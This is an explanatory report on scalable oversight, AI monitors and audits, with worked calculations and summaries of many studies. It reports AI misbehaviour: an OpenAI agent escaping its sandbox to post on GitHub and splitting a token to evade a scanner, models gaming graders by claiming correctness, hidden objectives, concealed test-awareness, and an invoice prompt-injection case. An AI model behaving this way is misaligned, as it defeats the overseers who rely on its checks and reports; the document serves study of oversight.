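Suppose the pharmacist's verdict depends on eight sub-judgements, each right 95% of the time, with independent errors. The probability that all eight are right is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. If each of the eight depends on eight smaller judgements that are equally reliable and independent, the probability that all 64 smaller judgements are right is only about 4%.

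This is too pessimistic if the verdict can survive some mistakes. A draft with 400 citations may still be the better one if a helper misjudges two of them. Repeating each check and taking a majority vote also helps a great deal, as long as the repeated checks are independent:

| Checks per sub-judgement | All 8 right | All 64 right |
|---|---|---|
| One | 66% | 4% |
| Three, with a majority vote | 94% | 63% |
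| Five, with a majority vote | 99% | 93% |

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed a million-step task without error by breaking it into the smallest possible steps, correcting errors at each step, and discarding outputs whose form suggested a mistake. Without correction, even an error rate of one in 10,000 would produce about 100 errors over a million steps.

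However, AI checkers often make the same mistakes, which makes repeated checks much less useful. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. By the usual formula for correlated votes, 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine was equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.4 independent judges, and the best single judge outperformed the panel.

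Better models may not solve this. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and Hossain and colleagues found stronger dependence among the most accurate judges, even those from different companies. Two checkers that are each wrong 5% of the time will both be wrong in 0.25% of cases if their errors are independent, but in 5% if they always fail together.

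Somebody also has to combine the helpers' findings. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a small pilot, split tax decisions among AI agents in several ways. Two versions with moderate splits produced 34 wrong decisions each, fewer than the 49 and 56 from two versions that gave one agent a broad task. The most finely divided version produced 46, and 39 of those first went wrong at the last step, where one agent had to reconcile all the earlier results.

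*Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that recursive reward modelling offers no good solution to this problem when the findings are correlated. Suppose twelve helpers each report that a dosing rule looks safe, but all rely on the same patient database. Each report may be accurate about that data, but a pharmacist who counts them as twelve separate pieces of evidence will be far too confident.

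### Judging a book without reading it

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI tried a form of the method on novels. The researchers divided each book into short passages. A model summarised the passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. At each level, people compared the model's summaries with the text it had been given, which above the first level was itself a set of summaries. They didn't have to read the book. Doing so would have made each judgement over 50 times as expensive.

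People read 40 popular books published in 2020 and rated the final summaries on a seven-point scale. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored six, as some human-written summaries did, but on average the model's were much worse than the human ones. The full-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single level, because errors from each level carried into the final summary.

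Splitting books into passages caused some errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, and the model reported a marriage proposal, though the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. A person who saw only that passage could have approved the mistake. Wu and colleagues point out that a theme can also disappear when it builds up through details that are each too minor for a chapter summary. Similarly, a dosing report might omit a rare side effect if each of thirty trials mentions a single case.

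Today's models can read a whole novel at once, so the summaries are mainly of historical interest. The saving in human time still matters, and so does the problem of judging a part without its context.

### Do critiques help people find flaws?

A year later, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) tested how well people found flaws in summaries with or without eight criticisms written by a model. Some of the summaries contained a flaw that their human author had planted. People found it 45% of the time with the criticisms and 27% of the time without them.

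The share of valid criticisms was about the same in both groups, so people were not simply accepting whatever the model wrote. Participants could take as long as they liked, and those with help spent slightly longer because they wrote down more flaws. The critic therefore extended their competence without saving them time.

Its successor, CriticGPT, reviewed computer code (OpenAI, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

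If criticising a solution is easier than solving the problem, judging the criticism may be easier still. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this with 32 graduates in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. On school mathematics questions, people working alone were right 66% of the time. A second group saw two of these solutions and was right 83% of the time. A third group also saw two critiques of the solutions and was right 91% of the time. A majority vote among five independent answers, which takes about the same total effort, was right 82% of the time.

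The gains were less consistent when AI wrote the solutions and critiques. On harder mathematics questions, people scored 44% alone, 69% with two solutions from the larger of two models, and 70% when they also saw its critiques. With a further level of critique, they scored 66%. The test had only 64 questions, so the last three scores differ by no more than three answers. Most of the benefit came from seeing the AI's solutions, and there is little sign here that people's scores keep rising with each added level of critique.

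The models in the study were poor at critiquing their own work. When one of them, Qwen2.5 14B, was shown one right and one wrong solution, it gave the right answer 55.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% when both solutions were wrong. Much stronger models now exist, but a helper that can only choose among the answers it receives would still fail when all of them are wrong.

### Should the helper show its verdict?

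Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, asked people to check 1,918 factual sentences written by an AI. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of human raters was right 80.6% of the time. The fact-checker attempted each sentence 50 times, and the researchers measured its confidence by how much those attempts agreed. On the 280 sentences where confidence was lowest, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

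On the difficult sentences, showing people the AI's reasoning along with its verdict made them less accurate when the AI was wrong. Showing only search results and quotations raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right, and did not measurably reduce it when the AI was wrong. With this help and several people voting on each sentence, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

In a later round, the raters had become better at the task, and the quotations no longer helped them. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them perform worse than they did alone. A company using such helpers would have to keep testing whether they help.

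Sending people only the uncertain cases saves a lot of time, because they saw only about 15% of the sentences. But the published figures imply that the AI was also confident and wrong about roughly 125 sentences, which no person checked. These made up most of the errors that remained after the best kind of help.

Newer studies also find that people accept bad suggestions. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two candidate answers to questions on which it had low confidence. When the model's suggestion was wrong, they adopted it 61% of the time. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found that groups of people corrected fewer of a model's errors with AI assistance than without it.

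*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) is more encouraging. With help from an AI, people reviewed requests for default judgments, the rulings a court can make when a defendant doesn't respond. They caught most of the AI's mistakes, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost by following its errors. But the AI was better than unassisted people on every requirement they checked, so these results may not carry over to an AI that is worse at the task than the person using it.

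### Why trust the helper?

*Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*, which criticises the approach, calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. Each system is supposed to be safe because the assistant used to evaluate it was safe, but nobody has yet shown how to build the first safe assistant, so the argument is like a proof by induction without a base case.

The pharmacist's citation checker seems to provide a base case, because she can check its work directly. This reply is reasonable for narrow helpers that make honest mistakes, but weaker if a helper behaves well on the samples she checks and badly elsewhere. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* notes that if each AI generation is to help establish the safety of the next, any such plan must start with a system that isn't secretly pursuing its own goals.

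Even an honest helper may fail to pass on useful knowledge. Saunders and colleagues found that their models were better at telling good summaries from bad ones than at explaining what was wrong with the bad ones, and that larger models did not close the gap. A helper may therefore rate a draft as poor without being able to tell the pharmacist why.

Developers increasingly let AI graders set the reward without a person in between, often by scoring answers against a list of criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that researchers have not studied enough how easily models can game these scores. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), models learned to claim in their answers that the answers were correct. When a grader rescored 3,082 of these answers with instructions not to reward such claims, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

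In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small AI judge graded answers to mathematics problems. The judge was given the correct answers, so it needed very little competence for this task. The model in training still learned to raise its scores by adding extra brackets and web-page tags, while its real accuracy peaked early. A change to the training method largely prevented this.

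*Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* suggests releasing a system only if people judge it safe both with and without AI help. A misleading helper could then block a safe system but could not by itself get a dangerous one approved. This precaution is of little use for the tasks that motivated recursive reward modelling, because people's unaided judgement is unreliable on those tasks.

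*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) says there is no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. AI graders are common, but a chain of helpers with a person evaluating at each level is still mostly a research idea.

### What happens as the gap grows?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how often a weaker AI can successfully oversee a stronger one in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had language models play four games in which one side acts as the overseer and the other tries to defeat it. They measured general ability with Elo, a rating system from chess in which a player rated 400 points higher should win about ten games out of eleven.

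They then calculated what would happen if a trusted model oversaw a slightly stronger one, which became the trusted overseer of the next, and so on. More steps make each gap smaller, but every step has to succeed. The table gives the estimates for a total gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
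| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious change in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is much higher than the other results, but a judge who guesses is right half the time, so it amounts to almost no oversight.

These figures are extrapolations and don't mean that real oversight would fail nine times out of ten. Engels and colleagues played single rounds, fitted lines to the results, and calculated the results for chains without running any, assuming that the steps are independent and the lines continue. In the Backdoor Code games they played, even the strongest attackers did not do much better than 50% against the weakest overseers, so the 10% estimate probably depends heavily on extending the lines beyond the models they tested.

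The games also leave out most of what Leike and colleagues proposed. They have no human evaluator and no reward model, and the stronger side doesn't learn from the overseer's verdicts. Researchers told the models to deceive, many of the planted backdoors would have been obvious to a person, and the escapes were role-play. The direction of the results is more useful than the percentages. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models made better overseers but hardly better opponents, while in Backdoor Code greater ability helped the attacker more than the overseer. So whether a chain of helpers can keep up may depend on the task.

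### Where the pharmacist's time and authority go

A trained citation checker could save the pharmacist most of her 33 hours per draft, but she first has to measure its accuracy. If she checks 300 of its verdicts and finds no mistakes, she can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%. At five minutes each, that takes 25 hours, which is worth the time if the checker is then used on hundreds of drafts. She would have to repeat the test from time to time, though, because the report writer changes during training and may learn to make the mistakes that the checker misses.

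The test also depends on her competence. If she misunderstands which patients a paper covers, she will mark the helper's correct verdicts as errors and train it to make the same mistake.

The evaluator's authority is to set the reward. She can overrule the citation checker by preferring a draft it criticised, provided that the developer records her choice rather than the checker's recommendation. Enough of these choices will change what the report writer learns. As with debate, her influence ends when training does. If the hospital installs the report writer in March and she finds in June that it ignores deaths in small trials, another low score won't stop the next report, so she needs someone with the power to withdraw the report writer.

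## What do AI monitors supply, and what do they leave to people?

An AI monitor checks a system while it works, after training has ended and an evaluator's scores no longer shape it. As monika_j and Hobbhahn write in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (2026), monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that AI companies use internally, and developers often build these monitors from their own models. One reason for using monitors is the amount of work to review. Vorwerck (2026) says in *Running auto mode in production* that reviewing every command becomes a bottleneck once an agent's sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

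### What can a monitor read?

The simplest monitors read an agent's actions, such as the commands it runs and the files it changes. A monitor at the pharmacist's hospital would see the agent's proposal to raise the opioid limit for every ward, which looks like an ordinary update.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. The monitor might find a sentence there such as "the guideline covers ventilated patients, but one limit for all wards is simpler". OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that reading this reasoning can be far more effective than reading actions and outputs alone.

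However, a model doesn't have to write down everything that affects its decision. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

This gives companies a reason to read a model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers it computes as it works. People can't interpret these numbers directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe the numbers in words and a second copy to recover the numbers from the description alone. If the second copy succeeds, the description must have kept much of the information.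 The method revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not say so. However, the training rewards accurate recovery and does not directly reward true descriptions.

The AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

### What can a monitor do?

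Suppose the hospital's agent submits the opioid limit at 11:50 p.m. and it goes live at midnight. If the monitor only keeps a log, it records the problem for whoever reads the log next week. If it can send alerts, it pages the pharmacist on call, who has ten minutes to find a computer and understand the case. If it can pause the agent, the change waits until she decides. If it can block actions, it stops the change without waiting for her.

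Logs and alerts don't move the midnight deadline, but an early alert can give people time to act before it. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to the report, the monitor OpenAI now uses would have "paged our security team more than a day before" the agents got in, but it was not running at the time. A day is probably enough to shut down some agents. But the warning time is OpenAI's own estimate, made after the break-in, and the quoted passage doesn't include the number of other alerts the security team would have had to read that day.

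A monitor can give the overseer more time only by pausing or blocking changes, and somebody must give it the power to do either. The hospital would have to route every change to the drug library through the monitor, because a monitor that only receives a copy of the agent's log can't stop anything. The hospital would also have to accept that a pause at midnight may delay an urgent correction to another drug's entry.

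People don't always want to give a monitor that power. Before Anthropic made automatic checking the default in its coding agent, Claude Code, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped all permission prompts. Users can still turn the automatic check off, so it has authority only while they, or their employer, leave it on.

### Nine true alerts among 5,000

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones, so it produces nine true alerts and about 5,000 false ones each day. At two minutes per alert, reviewing them all takes about 167 hours. If each reviewer can do six hours of careful work a day, the company needs 28 reviewers.

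In general, let *p* be the share of actions that are harmful, *d* the share of harmful actions the monitor catches, and *f* the share of harmless actions it wrongly flags. The share of alerts that are true is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Here that is about 0.18%, or one alert in 557. When harmful actions are this rare, a lower false-alarm rate saves far more of the reviewers' time than a higher detection rate:

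| Monitor | True alerts | False alerts | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 9 | 5,000 | 167 |
| Catches all ten harmful actions | 10 | 5,000 | 167 |
| Wrongly flags 0.05% | 9 | 500 | 17 |
| Wrongly flags 0.005% | 9 | 50 | 2 |

The false alerts also affect the reviewer's judgement. Someone who dismissed all 5,009 alerts unread would be right 99.8% of the time but miss every harmful action. The sepsis software that American hospitals used had a lower share of false alerts, about 88%.

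The calculation is somewhat too pessimistic, because reviewers needn't handle every alert separately. If 800 of the false alerts come from one harmless script, a person can dismiss them together after checking a few. The monitor can also judge whole sessions instead of single actions. If the million actions belong to 10,000 sessions and the monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of those, it raises only 50 false alerts. Each would take longer to review, though, and the error rate might rise above 0.5%, because a long session gives the monitor more chances to misread something.

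### OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents

OpenAI began monitoring whole sessions after problems with an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which the model was told to post some results only to Slack, the company's chat service. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and posted the results publicly on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model for including an access token, a kind of password. To keep the scanner from recognising the token, the model split it into two pieces and reassembled it later.

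A reviewer who approves one action at a time could miss the second case, because each step may look harmless. OpenAI withdrew access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions as it develops. When the monitor detects signs that the model is getting around a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user. The user examines the session and may let the model continue if the alarm was false.

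The user has time to decide, since the session stays paused until they answer. But they still need to understand why the monitor flagged a problem, which may take some knowledge of computer security. They also have a conflict of interest, because they gave the model the task and presumably want it finished. The hiring manager who is reluctant to correct an unfair ranking has a similar conflict.

OpenAI tested the monitor and its other new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be of low severity. It did not give detection or false-alarm rates. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill, which timed out before it ran. How severe that miss was depends on whether one judges the outcome or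 what the model tried to do.

OpenAI restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. It had deliberately made the first version of the safeguards cautious and was still adjusting them to interrupt people less. Those adjustments could reduce false alarms without letting more harmful actions through, but outsiders can't check this without the error rates.

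A monitor also has to run wherever the agents do, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators working inside a company check for this before testing how well the monitors detect misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the company's ability to oversee its agents and intervene in their actions as one of three things the public should be able to track.

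### Anthropic's automatic approvals

Anthropic has published error rates for auto mode, the automatic check in Claude Code. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the software lets low-risk actions through, such as reading a file or editing one inside the user's project, and a monitor checks the rest before they happen. The monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't talk it into approving something dangerous.

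This design does not use the written reasoning that OpenAI found so useful. Anthropic regards the two approaches as complementary. Monitoring actions can catch a dangerous command even when the reasoning behind it looks innocent, while monitoring reasoning can catch a bad intention behind commands that look harmless.

The check has two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. The second reviews whatever the first flagged, reasoning through each case.

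| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed (52 from real sessions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure is the most relevant to ordinary use because it comes from cases where an agent trying to help went further than its user wanted. There were only 52 such cases, so the true rate could easily be 10% or 30%.

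In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. The monitor had the technical knowledge to identify the risk but lacked information about what the user meant, which the user could have supplied in a few seconds.

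When the monitor blocks an action, it usually gives the agent a reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. A person gets involved after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a million harmless actions would produce 4,000 mistaken blocks, which would take people 133 hours to review. The agent handles most of these instead. This saves time only if the agent accepts the refusal. If the monitor wrongly allows a dangerous action, the case never reaches a person.

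Anthropic has since compared manual approval with auto mode in sessions that its safety system had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so differences in users or tasks may explain part of the gap. But the result fits the company's experiment with paid testers, who did much worse than the monitor.

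Those testers are a weak baseline. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already reviews every action carefully, and the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

Anthropic also runs monitors that draw on a model's internal activity. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that tools for translating this activity into text were forming the basis of monitors in production but were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They may still catch some problems that other monitors miss. A company that relied on them instead of reviewing actions would go beyond what their developers recommend.

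### When more review makes things worse

A cautious company might respond to a monitor's mistakes by sending more cases to a person. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses a simulation to show how this could reduce safety. No people took part, and Turan assumed the effect of fatigue instead of measuring it.

Turan's imaginary reviewer catches every dangerous action until she reaches her capacity, *C*. Her reliability then drops by two percentage points with each further case until it reaches 20%. After *n* cases it is

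max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)).

With a capacity of 25, she catches every dangerous action in the first 25 cases, 60% of those around the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied this to 125 actions of coding agents, most of them deliberately hard to judge. A language model scored most of the actions for risk, and simple rules scored the clear cases. Actions that scored above a chosen threshold went to the reviewer, and the rest ran automatically. Dangerous actions ran without review if the threshold was high, but if it was low, the reviewer tired from checking harmless actions and later approved dangerous ones.

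| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cases | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 cases | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 cases | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The percentages are high because the risk scores were poor on these hard cases, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to real systems. The general pattern is more useful, but it follows almost directly from the assumption that people get worse as they review more. The formula leaves out rest breaks and assumes that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake, which was far from true of Anthropic's paid testers.

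The simulation also doesn't show that a company should review fewer actions. Five reviewers who can each handle 25 actions could share the 125 and, on Turan's assumptions, catch every dangerous one. Sending fewer actions for review is best only if the company can't or won't provide more reviewers. A company that limits reviews needs risk scores accurate enough to pick out the dangerous actions.

An attacker could also exploit a tired reviewer. In one version, Turan placed a malicious action after 50 harmless ones. When the system sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the malicious action got through about 40% of the time. When the system sent only 26%, the reviewer was still fresh and caught the malicious action.

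### What should the approval screen show?

A monitor can also make each case easier to judge. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so the request seems fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

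The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four approval screens. Each volunteer decided on six harmless requests and six that broke the user's instructions, making 960 decisions in all.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
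| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| User's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice case, the last screen displayed a statement that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows" and would go to the auditor. The screen linked this statement to the relevant log entries but did not label the request a violation, so the volunteers still had to compare the request with the user's instructions.

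Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Going from the full log to the stated consequence had a smaller and less certain effect. After statistical adjustment, unsafe approvals fell by 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range was from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. The better-informed volunteers also approved slightly fewer safe requests, which suggests that some of them may simply have become more suspicious.

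The last screen took about five seconds less than the full log but twice as long as the short description. Better evidence can therefore increase the total review time a company needs, even when a summary makes that evidence quicker to use. If a company installed the better screen without adding reviewers, they would have less time than they need to use it.

Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, so the volunteers often had reason to pay attention. A reviewer who sees one true alert among 557 might skim even a well-written description of the consequences.

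Hossain and colleagues also did not test what happens when the summary is wrong. A confidently worded but false statement that "this limit applies only to ventilated patients" could make the pharmacist approve the dangerous change more quickly than she would without a summary. Links to the original guideline would help her only if she opened them. The researchers call for a study with deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries.

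The summaries in the experiment were correct because the researchers had prepared them. When they tested the monitor on its own, it raised an alert for 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and reported six as unknown because it lacked evidence. A reviewer who relied on the monitor would get no warning about the seven it missed.

The monitor could also block actions without involving a person. In simulated tasks with hidden malicious instructions, this reduced the number in which one agent did something forbidden from 52 of 120 to six. The agent also completed slightly fewer harmless tasks, 100 of 120 instead of 104. But when the monitor couldn't see some of the agent's activity, blocking every unknown case reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the unknown cases to people with a note of what evidence is missing. This would use human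 judgement where the monitor has the least evidence, though a person missing the same evidence may not know the answer either.

### What happens if nobody answers?

A monitor can check far more actions than people can. The one Hossain and colleagues built took a median of 24 milliseconds per check, and it would work just as fast at night. At the hospital, a monitor could mean that the pharmacist has to read only a handful of the 300 overnight proposals.

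That is useful only if the monitor chose the right ones. The hospital would have to test it on proposals with known errors, including the kind that caused the opioid mistake, and pharmacists would have to decide what counted as an error. Someone also has to set the level of risk at which the monitor sends a case to a person. If the manager who pays for the reviewers sets that level, a staff shortage may lead to fewer alerts even though the danger is the same.

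Rejecting a flagged change may not be enough if the agent keeps resubmitting it. Somebody must also be able to take the agent out of service.

Finally, the hospital has to decide what happens to a paused change when nobody responds. Claude Code ends the session if it reaches its limit on blocked actions while running without a user to ask. The hospital could likewise keep the old opioid limit until a pharmacist has reviewed the new one. If the new limit instead takes effect after an hour without an answer, the pause only delays the change from midnight to one o'clock.

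## What do audits supply, and what do they depend on?

An audit takes place away from live work, so auditors can spend a month on a single type of mistake, whereas a monitor has to keep up with the agent it watches.

In a model audit, auditors test what the system does. Suppose the hospital asks outsiders to check whether its dosing agent applies guidelines to the wrong patients, which sets the scope of the audit. The auditors need access to the exact version of the agent the hospital uses, and preferably to its training data and internal activity. They might test it by writing 500 guidelines that each cover one group of patients, and counting how often the agent proposes a limit for everyone. They report their findings to the hospital, which then retrains, restricts or withdraws the agent, or does nothing.

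A process audit examines an organisation's procedures and the claims it makes about them. The hospital might claim that a pharmacist properly reviews every proposal. To check this, auditors need staffing records, approval times and interviews with the pharmacists. The log records 300 human approvals, but the timestamps may show that all 300 took place within fifty minutes. The hospital could respond by hiring more reviewers or withdrawing the claim.

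Auditors can consult a pharmacologist and an engineer together, repeat a test that gave an odd result, and use cases with known answers. They can also look for rare faults. If the agent makes a certain mistake once in 1,000 proposals, auditors have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once in 3,000 test proposals. The pharmacist would need ten nights to review that many, and would have ten seconds to recognise the mistake.

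A process audit can also find that a conclusion is right but the evidence for it is weak. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a staff survey, which the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) criticised for its small sample and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of its own tests and other newer evidence. METR would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone.

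### Can auditors find a planted problem?

Researchers can test auditors by giving them a model with a fault that only the researchers know about. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this by training a model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when users would not want it. For example, the model had learned from invented documents that reward models like recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. They also trained the model not to reveal its objective.

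Four teams had up to three days to investigate the model without knowing its objective. Three could examine the model's internal workings and training data, and all three found the objective within the limit. The fourth could only prompt the model and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

This suggests that access matters a great deal, but four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from differences in skill. The training data also contained documents describing the preferences the model had learned to exploit. A model that picked up a bad objective by accident might have no such documents in its training data, so real auditors could have a harder search. They also wouldn't know whether there was anything to find.

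Three days of a research team's time is expensive, which is one reason to automate audits. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues gave the same model to an AI investigator. A single investigation found the hidden objective 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised the success rate to 42%. If ten investigations each had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 75% of the time, but someone would still have to work out which reports were right.

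*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI investigator on 56 models, each with one of 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret loyalty to a country. None admitted to the behaviour when asked directly. The investigator did best with tools that generated many varied prompts. Tools for reading internal activity sometimes helped, but several tools that worked well on their own did not help the investigator find more problems. The investigator may have used them badly or misunderstood their results.

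Models that had learned their behaviour from documents were easier to catch than those that had learned it from examples. Marks and colleagues' model had learned partly from documents, so auditors' success with it may overstate how well they would do on other models.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. An agent could follow every guideline during the audit and ignore some of them on the wards. Auditors can reduce this problem by making tests realistic, checking the model's internal activity for signs that it has recognised a test, and examining records of what it did in real use. They need the company's cooperation to get those records.

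### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its largest published audit of a single company, METR examined whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any speedup came from AI helping with the research. The answer affects how long people have to check each model before a more capable one replaces it.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the estimate from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

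Anthropic could decline individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. METR was therefore auditing Anthropic's records and explanations more than its models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Much of the public evidence for this comes from an index that combines benchmark scores.

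| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The last figure is lower, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. In an Associated Press story, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) report that METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI caused most of it, perhaps about 80%. The acceleration might not extend to messier tasks that are hard to grade.

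### What could METR publish?

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it had removed confidential details that might help its rivals speed up. METR could still publish its broadest conclusions about risk. It also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

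Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which is much better than an unmarked gap. But they can't check some of the most important reasoning. Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI). METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop further acceleration. Outside experts could have helped judge whether this conclusion was right, particularly since METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

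Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. Publishing a document that explains how a company doubled its pace could help competitors do the same and leave everyone less time for safety work. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and an outsider can't tell which purpose mattered more for a particular passage.

Other audits have needed less secrecy. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the danger of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the report, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the text notes otherwise. This may be because competitors have more to gain from learning how a company speeds up its research than from learning about these risks.

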